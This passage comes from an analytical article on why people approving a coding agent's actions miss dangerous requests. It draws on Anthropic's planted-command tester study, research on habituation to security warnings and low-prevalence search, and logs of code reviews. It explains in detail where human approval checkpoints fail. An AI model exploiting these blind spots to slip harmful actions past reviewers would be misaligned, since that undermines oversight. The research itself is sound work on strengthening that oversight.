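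Recall questions can help explain why someone approved a bad request after opening the right information. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, then asked the student what the aid had proposed, which readings she had opened and how those readings related to each other. This let the researchers distinguish three groups, and they found signs of each: students who hadn't looked at everything, students who had looked but couldn't report what they saw, and students who could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway.

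Because the sessions differed in length, the researchers had told all the students to expect five 30-minute blocks, which kept their expectations the same and prevented them from anticipating the real end. People can fail to recall a command even if they did read it, though. A programmer who recognises `npm test` at a glance may be unable to repeat its wording a minute later.

### Careful code review and careless approval

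Each of these measures applies only to the kind of review it was taken in, because people can be careful about one part of an automated system and lax about another. In the spacecraft simulation, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked more of the aid's earlier diagnoses, but they had not watched the system more closely while the aid reported no fault.

Developers who use coding agents describe a similar split. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers on how carefully they reviewed agent-written code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review, so both measures are self-reported. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate real difference.

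An agent that reads a password file or sends data to an outside service may leave no trace in the finished code, so a developer can read every line and miss it. This is a problem for any study that takes careful code review as a sign of careful approvals.

Wu and colleagues tested 76 pairings of a code-review habit with an approval habit and found a significant association in only six. Developers who said they inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in the code, less often approved four risky types of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. But those who consulted documentation when reviewing code more often let agents read secret files without close review.

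Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review. This association appeared in 48 of 77 comparisons, each of which paired a development activity with a type of action. It was most consistent for planning, software architecture, and security and compliance work, where it held for all seven types of action. It was absent for documentation and research.

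## How scrutiny changes over repeated prompts

Anthropic's testers denied about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each approval may reduce users' attention a little, or users may deny less because they are tired, have come to trust the agent, or no longer expect a bad request. The cause matters because a rest helps a tired user but not one who has decided that the agent never makes mistakes.

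### Four explanations for a decline

Habituation is the weakening of a user's response to a prompt they have seen many times. Fatigue is a general loss of concentration, which should also affect the user's other work. Learned trust is the user's conclusion, based on the agent's record, that its requests are usually fine. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when finding them is the whole task.

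| Explanation | After a break | After a change in the prompt's appearance | After a visible error by the agent | When bad requests become more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Detection partly recovers | Detection recovers | Little change | Little change if the prompts look the same |
| Fatigue | Detection recovers | Little change | A brief rise at most | Little change |
| Learned trust | Little change | Little change | Detection rises | Detection rises if users notice the bad requests |
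| Prevalence effect | Little change | Little change | A small rise | Detection rises |

These predictions each assume a single cause, but real users probably show a mixture. A new layout can distinguish habituation from fatigue, but a break cannot. Trust and the prevalence effect are harder to tell apart because both develop over a run of harmless requests. Switching the user to an unfamiliar agent can help, since it should reduce trust without necessarily changing how rare the user thinks bad requests are.

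### Repeated security warnings

The best evidence on habituation comes from studies of computer security warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time, held attention better.

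In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied habituation for longer, scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, 20 warnings appeared four times in the same form, and another 20 appeared four times with a different colour, symbol or animation. They also showed 20 new pictures of ordinary software each day. Fatigue should dull the response to new pictures too, so comparing them with repeated pictures separated habituation from fatigue.

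People's gaze settled on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Participants only rated how severe each warning was, so this experiment could not show whether they would have obeyed it.

A second experiment did measure obedience. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day from an Android app store that the researchers secretly ran. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. Over the three weeks, the share of dangerous apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55% when the warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% when the warnings' appearance changed.

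Rarity cannot explain this decline, because about 37% of the warnings contained a dangerous permission. Tiredness is also an unlikely cause when people see about five warnings a day. Learned trust may have contributed, since students who installed a dangerous app suffered no harm. But a new background colour is no reason to trust an app less, so the final 21-point gap between the groups suggests habituation. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings could reflect trust, declining effort or slower habituation.

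The evidence for recovery in the app study is weaker. The odds of rejecting a dangerous app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, but this result was statistically significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. The analysis also left out 32 of the original 134 students, who had stopped taking part within the first week.

In the researchers' statistical model, seeing 50 unchanging warnings cut the odds of rejecting a dangerous app to about a quarter of what they were. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is about the same reduction in odds. The match is probably a coincidence, because the students saw 50 warnings over about two weeks and the testers saw theirs in one session.

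An older experiment by Bravo-Lillo et al. (2013), which Vance and colleagues summarise, is closer to Anthropic's design. People saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. Such results may depend on what participants stand to gain. According to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026), a 2019 replication of a study on habituation to security warnings added a payment, used a different statistical test, and appears not to have reproduced the original data.

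Users can also become habituated to a dangerous prompt that they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and obeyed it less. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the researchers attribute it to habituation rather than fatigue. A later journal article with the same title reports three further experiments in which a different appearance or way of responding reduced this carry-over. Coding agents often use one layout for every command. Anthropic changed only the text of an ordinary prompt, so its planted commands looked as similar to the harmless ones as possible.

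### Rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues first studied how a target's rarity affects visual search, using a simulated baggage check. When they cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. It also describes one cause that resembles reflexive approval. After many "no target" answers, people get into the habit of pressing that button and may press it too soon.

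Repeated approval prompts differ slightly from classic vigilance experiments, in which people watch for a brief signal and miss it if their attention lapses. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, an X-ray or a scan stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. An approval prompt usually does too, so a user whose mind wanders for a moment can still read it before answering. Lapses may still matter, however. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

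The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. The failure of forced delays suggests that disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds may not help, although reading a command differs from searching an image.

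Since a reviewer has good reason to deny less when bad requests are rare, some of the decline may even be rational. Suppose she starts with no idea how common bad requests are and then sees n requests that all seem harmless. A standard estimate of the chance that the next one is bad is

1 / (n + 2)

The user's estimated chance that the next request is bad is 14% after 5 requests and 1.9% after 50. If her d′ is 1.26, as with the short descriptions in the four-interface study, and she treats approving a bad request and denying a good one as equally serious, her best policy leads her to deny 21% of bad requests after the first 5 prompts but only 0.6% after 50. She still reads every request just as carefully, but she needs stronger evidence to deny one. Equal weights ignore how much worse some missed actions are, but testers in an artificial environment may well have weighed the mistakes roughly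 equally.

Planting bad requests can change the behaviour a study is trying to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with known answers and feedback, students found more Ts in the original displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. The researchers conclude that the extra targets worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

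Noticing a seeded action could make participants more alert. Someone who has caught two uploads of stolen passwords will probably look harder at the next upload, though not necessarily at the next deletion. A study with many seeded actions may therefore overstate how well people review requests in ordinary use, and may hide a decline in scrutiny. Showing each participant only one seeded action avoids this, but the researcher then has to measure changes in scrutiny by comparing different people at different points in the session.

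### Who reaches the fiftieth prompt?

Anthropic made this kind of comparison, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. The difference measures the effect of earlier prompts only if the testers who encountered the command late were otherwise like those who encountered it early. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average, but in its post Anthropic says only that the swap happened "partway through each session", not how it chose the moment.

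If the software swapped the text after 20 minutes, testers who clicked through quickly would have answered more prompts by then, so the group with 50 or more prompts would contain more hasty people. Suppose careful testers deny 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones deny 3%, however many prompts they have seen. If 64% of the early group and 9% of the late group are careful, detection falls from 17% to 5% although nobody's attention has changed. That is a large difference between the groups, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

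Testers also affect how many prompts they see. Giving the agent many small tasks may increase the number, and telling it not to ask again about a type of command will reduce it. Dropout is a third problem, since only people who keep working reach the fiftieth prompt. They might be more conscientious than those who leave, in which case the true decline in scrutiny would be steeper than the reported one.

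Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked the planted commands at about the same rate regardless of session length. This is useful evidence that the later commands were not much harder to recognise, at least for a classifier, but it doesn't show whether the testers differed.

The decline is also hard to interpret without the false-denial rate. If testers denied 3% of ordinary prompts early on and 0.5% later, their d′ would be 0.93 at both points, and the whole decline would come from greater reluctance to deny. If the false-denial rate stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen to 0.24, which is close to rubber-stamping. The post also doesn't give the size of either group, so 5% could be two testers out of 40 or ten out of 200.

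Given the experiments on warnings, repeated prompts probably had some effect on the testers, but the 12-point difference may not be a good estimate of its size.

### Measuring decline and recovery

A better study would randomise the planted command's position before the session starts, for instance to prompt 5, 20, 40 or 60 in the online shop. The position must be a count of prompts rather than a time, so that fast and slow workers have answered the same number of prompts when they reach it. Everyone should answer the same number of ordinary prompts, of similar length and difficulty, with the "don't ask again" option switched off. The researcher should also rotate the planted commands so that each appears early for some people and late for others, and check that each fits the agent's work wherever it appears.

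Randomisation does not prevent people from leaving the study early. Suppose the software assigns 200 people to prompt 5 and 34 of them (17%) deny the seed. It assigns another 200 to prompt 60, but 40 leave before reaching it, and 8 of the remaining 160 (5%) deny the seed. If none of the 40 would have denied it, the late detection rate is 4%. If all of them would have, the rate is 24% and the decline disappears. Neither extreme is likely, but the researcher should report how many people left before each position and pay participants enough to finish.

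A recovery phase begins after prompt 60. The software randomly assigns each participant to one of five conditions: a ten-minute break, a new prompt layout, a visible mistake by the agent, a burst of bad requests, or no change. A second seed appears at a random point in the next 20 prompts, so the researcher can see whether detection recovers and how long the recovery lasts. Telling 17% from 5% requires 103 people per group, or about 515 in total. Some participants should skip the first seed, because it might put people on guard for the second.

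Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, offer another way to isolate the effect of repetition. They work mainly on medical software that advises doctors, and they found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such assistance dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use it. They define a habituation effect at time t, which for approval prompts would be

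Δₜ = (detection rate at t among people prompted from the start) − (detection rate at t among people prompted for the first time at t)

For example, half of the participants could receive prompts from the beginning, while the other half receive none for the first 40 minutes. If the experienced group then denies 5% of seeds and the new group 15%, Δ is −10 percentage points. Session length cannot explain the gap, because both groups have worked with the same agent for 40 minutes. But answering prompts also tires people and teaches them that bad requests are rare, so Δ combines these effects with habituation in the narrow sense. The recovery phase is still needed to separate them.

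Wang and Baiocchi recommend varying when people start and stop receiving assistance, with some people always receiving it and some never receiving it. They also show that a common alternative, randomly switching assistance on or off for each decision, gives biased results if earlier exposure changes later behaviour. A study that randomly showed or hid the approval prompt for each action would have the same problem, because its participants would never be new to prompts or fully used to them.

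To find out whether attention declines in everyone or collapses in a few people, the researcher needs several seeds per person, spread over many prompts to keep them rare. Six seeds among 300 prompts over a week would give a base rate of 2%. She can then extend the earlier mixed-effects model so that each person's criterion and sensitivity can change over time:

z(P(deny)) = −(cᵢ + uᵢ × t) + (d′ᵢ + vᵢ × t) × s + wⱼ

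Here t is the number of earlier prompts in units of 50, and s and w are defined as before. A positive uᵢ means that person i becomes more reluctant to deny anything, and a negative vᵢ means that person i gets worse at telling bad requests from good ones. Extra terms for the prompts after a break allow both to recover. The model for the app study gave each student a separate starting level, but the slope for each type of warning was shared by all students, so it could not show how much the decline varied between them. Even with six seeds per person, estimates of individual slopes would be rough, and the model would mostly be useful for estimating how widely the slopes vary.

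### Code reviewers over seven months

A decline in scrutiny over weeks or months is harder to study in an experiment, so researchers have looked at records of real reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Their data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub.

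| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, first half against second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approvals, first tenth against last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes, first tenth against last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first tenth against last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review, first half against second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

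About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. Yu and colleagues think reflexive habituation under a growing workload best fits the combination of more approvals, fewer comments and longer delays, but they say they cannot establish the cause. The main rival explanations therefore need closer examination.

Approval of agents' pull requests may have risen because the agents' code got better. All four agents in the study were updated during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. The researchers tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the calendar date and found that experience predicted approval better. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. From January to June, the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects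 fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose. Reviewers therefore probably did not become more lenient in general, but better agent code would produce the same pattern.

The way the study counts approvals makes this explanation more plausible. The approval rate is the share of reviews that are approvals, and one pull request can receive several reviews. A reviewer who comments twice before approving has an approval rate of 33%. If her next pull request needs only one round of comments, the rate for that one is 50%. She approved both, and she may have read the second just as carefully.

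A drop in comments is ambiguous for the same reason. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56), which the researchers interpret as declining effort. But many comments point out problems, so a reviewer who finds fewer problems will write fewer comments and approve more, even if she looks just as hard.

The requests may have become easier to review. The median number of changed lines stayed about the same, so they did not simply get smaller. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because twenty lines of documentation take less thought than twenty lines of login code. Project maintainers may also have learned which tasks to give to agents.

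Backlog is the most natural explanation for the delay. The clock started when someone opened the pull request, so the 13.5 hours includes nights, meetings and time in a queue, and the increase does not measure time spent reading. The study found no clear link between longer delays and approval (correlation 0.08, p ≈ 0.21), though a busier reviewer might well read less carefully.

The study gives good evidence that reviewers' answers changed and much weaker evidence that their scrutiny fell. Independent programmers could help test whether it did by grading a sample of early and late pull requests without knowing their dates or outcomes. If experienced reviewers approved a larger share of the defective pull requests than they had as beginners, better code could not explain the increase.

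### When scrutiny rises again

Scrutiny can also increase with repetition, as it did in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The six tasks came in two rounds, each with one silent defect, one visible failure and one correct solution. Between the rounds, participants saw whether their first three solutions had been right. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

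Participants went beyond the required checks in almost the same share of silent-defect tasks in both rounds. But they recognised the defect in 54.3% of these tasks in the second round, up from 30.6% in the first, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the task. Feedback is a likely reason. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice could also have helped, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. At work, people approving an agent's commands rarely learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

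The order of tasks within a round hints at how long renewed attention lasts. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit a user who becomes suspicious after an error and relaxes as soon as the agent gets something right.

However, the 24 tasks came from only 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. A test that accounted for this gave p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for this. Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (38.9%). The two groups' 12 and 1 successes add up to 13 of 35 tasks, but 40% would be 14, and a difference of one task matters when one group has only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and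 recommend larger studies that vary the timing of the warning independently.

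## Why a miss may not mean inattention, and a catch may not mean judgement

Suppose five participants in the online shop approve the upload of the password file. One read the prompt carefully, but it showed only the file's name. Another saw all the details but didn't know what that kind of file contains. A third had nothing to lose if a pretend shop leaked its passwords, a fourth assumed the researchers would never let a dangerous command run, and the last trusted the agent's judgement over their own. Their approvals lower the detection rate just as much as approvals from people who clicked without looking.

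Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling people complacent blames them for failing to detect a signal, when the cause may be a badly designed system (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). To find out why people miss a seeded action, a researcher can show all participants the same action and change one other thing for a randomly chosen group.

| Possible reason for the miss | Control condition | Result that would support it |
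|---|---|---|
| The prompt lacked the necessary facts | Add the facts | Detection rises |
| The user lacked the skill | Ask for a careful review with unlimited time | Detection stays low |
| Nothing seemed to be at stake | Vary what participants can earn or lose | Detection rises with the amount |
| The user trusted the study to be safe | Ask participants afterwards | People who approved say they expected no harm |
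| The user deferred to the AI | Name a person as the source of the same request | Detection rises |

### Running the control conditions

Any facts the researcher adds should go into legitimate requests too. If only the password upload has a line about the file's contents, participants can pick it out by the extra line. The line should say what the file contains without calling it dangerous, because a warning would test whether people obey warnings. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied the information they gave to professional radiologists. The radiologists did no better on average with the AI's predictions, but they did better with contextual information that the AI didn't have. Some of their errors without that context were therefore due to missing information.

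The careful review shows what people can do when they try. If they miss the seed despite having unlimited time and all the facts, they probably lack the skill to recognise it. Without those facts, the test could not measure skill. A catch is harder to interpret, because telling people to look carefully also suggests that there is something to find.

To test the effect of stakes, the researcher could give everyone a $10 bonus and tell half of them that they will lose $8 of it if a harmful action goes through, and the other half that they will lose 50 cents. She also needs to deduct money for refusing legitimate requests, or participants could protect their bonus by denying everything. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018) used a simulation to study how risks and costs relate to people's security decisions. It cites an experiment by Christin and colleagues that instead offered people money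 to run arbitrary code. Losing $8 is a poor substitute for leaking an employer's customer database, so a small effect of payment wouldn't prove that real stakes have a small effect.

Participants' trust in the study is a familiar problem in laboratory research on browser warnings, where participants have said they behaved differently than they would at home because the laboratory felt safe. If researchers ask about this afterwards, someone who never read the command can give the same explanation as an excuse. Researchers should therefore ask participants to describe the command before asking whether they thought it could do harm. A participant who says she assumed the upload was fake is more believable if she has already explained that the command would have uploaded the passwords.

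### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

A researcher can measure deference to AI by showing everyone the same error and changing only who is said to have made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off in either case.

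The checklist supplied the necessary facts and made the fair mark easy to work out, so missing information and lack of skill can't explain much of the result. When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports as a 22% increase. Without adjustment, the increase is 14%.

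When the mark was too generous, teachers were slightly closer to the fair mark with the AI label, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interval runs from 0.63 points closer to 0.41 points further away, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous marks.

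Deference to AI accounts for less than a fifth of the teachers' error. Their marks were off by 1.39 points when the harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, and the AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points. Teachers may have stayed close to the suggested mark whoever it came from, or thought the student deserved less than the checklist implied. Without the colleague condition, the whole error could easily have looked like deference to AI.

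Asking teachers whether they trusted AI would not have revealed the effect. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh. The reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues theorise that harshness makes an AI seem competent, and they estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that theory. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have rated the AI partly to justify that mark.

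Monash Business School emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most. The paper's claims are more cautious because the intervals for some of these groups overlap.

In the online shop, the researcher could show everyone the same command, but tell some participants that the agent wants to run it and others that a colleague called Sam does. The label may also change how likely participants think the request is to be bad. Someone who believes that the agent makes fewer mistakes than Sam has a reason to check its requests less, and this isn't blind deference. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) avoided this problem in an experiment with 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians judged written cases of urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal, which was presented with the same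 accuracy whether it was labelled as an AI prediction or as the result of a common dipstick test. An approval study could tell participants that 2% of past requests from each source had been bad.

People sometimes give AI predictions too little weight, as radiologists did in a study by Agarwal and colleagues, so a researcher can't assume that the label will increase approvals.

### Catches that need no judgement

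A user can also deny a seeded action without working out what is wrong with it. If a command to erase the disk appears while the agent is running tests, she may deny it because it looks like a glitch. To check for this, the researcher can show other participants an equally unexpected but harmless command, such as one that prints next month's calendar. If they deny that command nearly as often as the first group denied the erasure, the erasure denials mostly reflected surprise.

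Some participants will deny the seed because they suspect a test. The researcher can ask about this before revealing the purpose of the study, but excluding everyone who says yes would remove many of those who caught the seed by reading, since spotting it is a good reason to become suspicious. It would be better to report the detection rate with and without them. She can also ask participants who saw no seed the same question, to find out how many people claim to have been suspicious anyway.

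Blanket denial is easier to detect because it also raises the false-denial rate. But a participant may deny a request because she objects to the agent's whole approach rather than to the specific action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between these two kinds of denial. A participant who thinks the agent has no reason to upload anything while fixing a date bug will deny the password upload without noticing the passwords. Her judgement about the task is reasonable, but the researcher learns little from it about whether she would catch a theft hidden in an upload she expected.

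*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* shows that it can be hard to tell what a catch means. Each of its 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight others. Each task used a website with one manipulative trick, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. People avoided the trick more often when supervising for 10 of the 16 tricks, equally often for four and less often for two. The paper's text says that supervision helped in 14 tasks, which seems to count the four ties as improvements.

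One website misleadingly suggested that people had to register an account. Only 25% of people avoided registering when they supervised the agent, compared with 40% when they worked alone. Most people fell for the trick even when they worked alone, so supervision probably wasn't the main reason for the misses. About 11 people saw each trick in each condition, so the difference amounts to at most two people.

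The catches are harder to credit to the supervisors. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a supervisor who let the video play to the end without watching could have counted as avoiding most of the 11. The five tricks Operator asked about are a better test of the person, and the average avoidance rate for those was 33% when people worked alone and 54% when they supervised.

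Some of that increase may have come from people giving up on the task. Participants often stopped the agent when it did something they didn't expect, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and the study counted this as avoiding the trick even if they hadn't recognised it. When asked whether they had noticed a trick, they answered "no" 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Because every website contained a trick, the study couldn't show how often they would have stopped the agent on an honest one.

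### Splitting a low detection rate into parts

Control conditions let researchers estimate how much each problem contributes to the misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the online shop's researcher randomly assigns participants to three groups. In the group using the agent as they ordinarily would, 15% deny the password upload. In the group told to inspect every request carefully, with no time limit, 55% deny it. In the group given the same instruction and time, plus a prompt that states what the file contains, 85% deny it.

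Telling people to inspect requests, without changing the prompt, raised the share who caught the upload from 15% to 55%. Many people could therefore have caught it with the information they already had, but the increase doesn't show why they hadn't. The instruction might have overcome a habit of clicking, given people a reason to care, removed time pressure or led them to expect an attack.

The gap may not reflect better judgement. If the false-denial rate rose from 3% to 24% when people were told to inspect, d′ would be about 0.84 in both groups, and only their readiness to deny would have changed. If the false-denial rate stayed at 3%, d′ would rise from 0.84 to 2.0.

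The 30-point gap between 55% and 85% measures how much the added facts help people who are already looking carefully. To measure how much they would help in ordinary use, the researcher needs a fourth group that sees the fuller prompt but gets no special instruction.

| | Ordinary use | Told to inspect carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 15% | 55% |
| Prompt with the missing facts | Not measured | 85% |

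If the fourth group denied 20% of the uploads, including the facts would raise the denial rate by only 5 percentage points in ordinary use, and a company that improved its prompts without getting people to read them would gain very little. If the group denied 60%, the increase would be 45 points, and better prompts would solve much of the problem without asking users to be careful. The results from the three measured groups fit either case.

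The last 15% approved the upload even with the facts and an instruction to look. They may not have understood what an outside address is, may have ignored the instruction, or may have thought the upload was acceptable. More time would probably not help most of them. The researcher would have to ask them why they approved it.

These are also differences between groups, so they don't identify which individuals would have changed their answer. If each group had 200 people, sampling error alone would make each gap uncertain by about 8 or 9 points either way.

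### When skipping the review makes sense

Some users may decide not to look because looking isn't worth the time. Inspecting a request pays when

p × d × L > cost of looking

where p is the probability that the request is bad, d is the probability that the user catches a bad request by looking, and L is the loss if it goes through. This d is an ordinary probability and differs from the sensitivity measure d′.

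Suppose a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour and checking a request takes her ten seconds, or about $0.17. She catches 80% of bad requests when she checks, and each bad request that goes through costs $500. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a check saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.40, so it is worth her time. If one in 10,000 is bad, it saves only $0.04. She breaks even when about one request in 2,400 is bad.

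Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. At 100 prompts a day, this programmer would spend 17 minutes, or about $17 of her time, looking at all of them. If one request in 10,000 is bad, this would prevent an average of $4 in losses a day, so she would be about $13 a day better off approving everything unread.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about computer security advice in general. In his example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that protects against it completely is worth following only if it takes each user less than about one second a day, because everyone has to follow it every day and few would have become victims. Herley also argued that, as far as he could determine, every certificate warning that browsers showed to users was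 a false alarm. This means p in the formula was practically zero, and people who ignored the warnings lost nothing.

*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011), an economics paper, models people who can process only a limited amount of information. They end up unprepared for unlikely events that call for a response unrelated to their usual one. A bad request from an agent may be such an event, because it is rare and calls for a denial after a long run of approvals.

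One reply is that users don't know p and may badly underestimate it. If one request in 1,000 is bad, about 61% of users will receive no bad ones in their first 500. Others will approve a bad one and never find out. Aerossurance describes a similar mistake by track workers near Doncaster in England in 2015. They had walked back along the railway once without stopping the trains and nothing had happened, so they assumed it would be safe after lunch too, and had a near miss.

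Users can also treat different kinds of requests differently. The average p may be one in 10,000, but if one upload in 100 is bad, looking at an upload is worth $4. The argument for skipping review is therefore strongest for test runs and file listings. It is weak for uploads, provided that the user can tell at a glance which requests are uploads.

Another reply is that other people may bear much of the loss. If the programmer bears only $50 of the $500 and one request in 1,000 is bad, looking saves her $0.04 per request, which is less than it costs her, but it saves everyone affected $0.40 in total. Skipping the review is rational for her but harmful overall. Herley describes a similar division of losses in banking, where US rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days. Banks therefore had much more to gain from their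 customers' vigilance than the customers did.

*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* cites work by Böhme and Grossklags that treats users' attention to security warnings as a scarce public good. A company that adds an unnecessary prompt uses up attention that users may need for another company's warning, without compensating anyone.

A user who has decided never to inspect requests is rubber-stamping even if she has good reasons, and the checkpoint protects nobody. But why she doesn't look affects what would help. If she has weighed the possible loss against the time inspection takes, she should look more often when the loss rises or inspection becomes quicker. If she clicks out of habit, a larger loss will change her behaviour less. A study can test this by varying the possible loss and the inspection time. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that their scrutiny depends on the importance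 of the task, the consequences of an action and time pressure. This fits the idea that they make such a trade-off, though people may describe their habits as more deliberate than they are.

### What could have biased the tester study

Anthropic's testers denied 13.6% of the planted commands, but they had little reason to fear approving one, since a destructive command in a test environment could not have damaged their own projects. With L close to zero, spending ten seconds checking a command would not have been worthwhile even if one in ten had been dangerous. This probably made the detection rate lower than it would have been for the same people on their own computers. A tester might even have read the command, realised that it could only damage a disposable environment and approved it for that reason.

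Payment could have raised or lowered detection, and Anthropic does not report the terms. A fixed fee for each session would reward testers for finishing quickly, which would lower detection. Payment for quality, or the hope of being hired again, could have made them more careful. Professional testers may also be more used to looking for faults than ordinary users, which would raise detection.

Testers' knowledge that they were being evaluated would have raised detection if it made them more careful in general or if they guessed that their approvals mattered. But they had signed up for a coding study, so many may have assumed they were being judged on their code and hurried through the approval prompts to spend more time on it.

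The lack of stakes seems the most serious of these influences, so 13.6% is probably too low for people working on systems they care about. However, surprise may have raised the figure if the planted command didn't fit what the agent was doing. The post doesn't say whether anyone asked the testers afterwards if they had noticed the command, suspected a test or thought that approving it was safe. Those questions would have been easy to ask, and the answers would have helped to show which of these influences mattered.

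The lack of stakes is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the testers and the classifier. To match the classifier's 937 blocks, 794 of the 910 testers who approved the command (87%) would have had to deny it under more realistic conditions. That would be a very large effect, though even a moderate one could easily double or triple the testers' 13.6% denial rate.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A mistake there can do serious damage, so users have much more reason to look than the testers did, and 13.6% may be a poor estimate of how often they would catch one.

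## Testing review in products people use for real work

People who approve an agent's actions in their own projects have something to lose, unlike participants in a test environment, and many have been answering prompts for months. Companies that make agents already record these decisions. But their logs seldom include whether a request should have been approved, and the users who still receive prompts may differ from those who don't.

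### What a product log contains

A log can record each decision, its approval latency, any edit the user made before approving, and whether someone later undid the action. Of these, later reversals come closest to showing whether the decision was correct. If a developer approves a change to a file and restores the old version an hour later, the approval may have been a mistake.

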